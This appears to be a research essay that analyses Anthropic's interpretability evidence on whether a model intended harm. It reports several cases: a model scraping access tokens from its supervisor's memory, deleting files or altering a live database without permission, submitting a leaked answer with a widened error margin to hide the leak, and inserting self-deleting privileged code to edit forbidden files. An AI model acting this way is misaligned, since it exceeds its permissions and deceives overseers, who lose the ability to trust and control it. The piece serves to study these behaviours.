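Anthropic monitored training by flagging runs in which a feature for something like deception or unsafe behaviour was stronger than in 99 per cent of a comparison set, then sorting and reviewing them. This method doesn't give a rate of false alarms. In one flagged run, the model had to delete some files, but a bug left it without a deletion tool, so it emptied them instead. A feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while it considered doing this. Emptying the files was a valid solution, so either the model treated the missing tool as a prohibition or the label is too specific.

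In a more serious case, a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit a signed change. The model said it lacked the credentials to sign it, and the user replied, "But you did it before!" The model then searched the system for access tokens and finally tried to extract them from the memory of the process supervising it. A feature for security risks was active when the search began and grew stronger during the memory scan, and the verbalizer described the plan as "risky". Anthropic concludes that the model represented its actions as possibly unsafe, but found no clear evidence that the model knew they were wrong. In legal terms, that is closer to recklessness than to purpose. The tokens were a means of signing the change, but the security risk did not help with the task.

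When the researchers steered the model by subtracting a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code", it stopped searching for credentials and tried ordinary methods. Surprisingly, adding the feature also stopped the search, because the model called the task unsafe and refused. In some other settings, adding a moderate amount made bad behaviour more common, but at higher strengths the model mostly refused.

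Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky action and its badness. If so, subtracting it would remove the idea of searching memory, and adding enough of it would trigger the model's training to refuse. The subtraction result alone could wrongly suggest that the model wanted the risk, because suppressing an expected harm should stop an agent that needs the harm. The refusals are evidence against this, since making a wanted outcome more prominent should not make the model refuse.

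The researchers also collected real cases in which the model had acted destructively without proper permission, for example by deleting files or altering a live database when someone had only asked a diagnostic question. They cut each record off just before the destructive step and had the model continue from there many times. The model was less likely to take the destructive step when it deliberated first. Steering it towards emotions such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" made it deliberate less and act destructively more often. Steering it towards frustration, paranoia or a "perfectionist" personality had the opposite effects. The researchers then compared activations before the original destructive actions with those before harmless steps in similar records, and found a similar pattern.

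This is some evidence against version C. An agent that wanted the damage for its own sake would have little reason to hold back after thinking about it, unless it also expected to be caught. It is weaker evidence against version B, because an agent that uses a harm as a means may also dislike it and decide, after thinking, that the benefit isn't worth it. The steering experiments show that a general tendency towards caution affects how often the model does damage, but they don't show what part the expected damage played in any particular plan.

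Habit may also explain some of these actions. In some cases, a simple text search of the training data turned up examples that had directly rewarded very similar actions. This worked better than trying to explain in terms of features how training had changed the model's behaviour. The researchers found that difficult, partly because the effect of a given feature often changed as training went on. For the same reason, researchers need to retest a feature in each new version of a model.

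In a June 2026 card, Anthropic reported that internal evidence from Claude Mythos 5 indicates that the model is aware that its reckless or destructive actions are transgressive while it engages in them. That awareness would go beyond foresight, since the model would represent the action as breaking a rule as well as having a bad result. But a person can know they are breaking a rule without breaking it for that reason. In September, Anthropic said that Mythos 5.1's rare attempts to get round safety checks were aimed at finishing the user's task "rather than pursuing any independent goal". Anthropic based this on monitoring how people inside the company used the model, not on the model's activations. If this is right, it rules out version C for those cases but leaves A and B open.

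Internal evidence can also show whether a model believes the situation is real. In Anthropic's automated tests of Mythos Preview, which excluded scenarios that mentioned testing, 7.6 per cent of the model's turns showed some sign that it took the situation for a test, and in most of these it didn't say so. Another 9.4 per cent were ambiguous. Unstated awareness was especially common in scenarios about self-preservation and shutdown, which weakens any conclusion about intended harm drawn from such experiments.

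### Accidents and cover-ups

In rare cases, early versions of Mythos Preview broke a rule and hid what they had done. Anthropic did not see this in the final version. In one case, the model had instructions not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While working on a different problem, it wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. It submitted the leaked figure without saying where it came from. It also widened the figure's margin of error, writing that it should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

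No concerning features were active when the model wrote the search, but features associated with cheating became strongly active once the answer appeared. We would expect this if the search was an accident and the rest was deliberate. The absence of features is weaker evidence than their presence, since the researchers might not have had a feature for a subtler plan. Features for avoiding suspicion were active while the model was choosing the margin of error. These features and the model's own words make a good case that it chose a wide margin as a means of hiding the leak, because the width served no other purpose. This is the most direct evidence of intended deception in the card, though the model's words are stronger evidence than the features.

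The other case is harder, and much closer to the problem of telling version A from version B. The model needed to edit files that it had no permission to change. It inserted code into a configuration file so that the code would run with higher privileges and then delete itself. The model wrote in a comment that the deletion would keep later comparisons between files clean. If that was the real reason, the loss of evidence was a side effect of tidying up, but if the model had the code delete itself so that nobody would notice it, removing the evidence was the means of avoiding detection.

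The features favour the second explanation. Some features related to strategic manipulation were active while the model ran the cleanup commands, and the verbalizer described a "cleanup to avoid detection". However, a model that was only tidying up might also represent that its cleanup would hide the evidence, just as the version A agent represents the loss of the records. Anthropic reports no steering experiment on this episode. The planning experiments and the search for planted behaviours did not compare a harmful means with a matched side effect either.

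In such an experiment, researchers would intervene before the model planned the exploit. They could suppress its expectation that the cleanup would hide anything, leave its expectation of clean file comparisons intact, and run the model many times. They would also need comparison runs in which they suppressed an unrelated feature by the same amount. If the model still made its code delete itself as often as before, and other tests confirmed that the suppression had worked, the comment would probably be true. If the model stopped making its code delete itself but still carried out the exploit competently, the deletion had probably been meant to hide the exploit.
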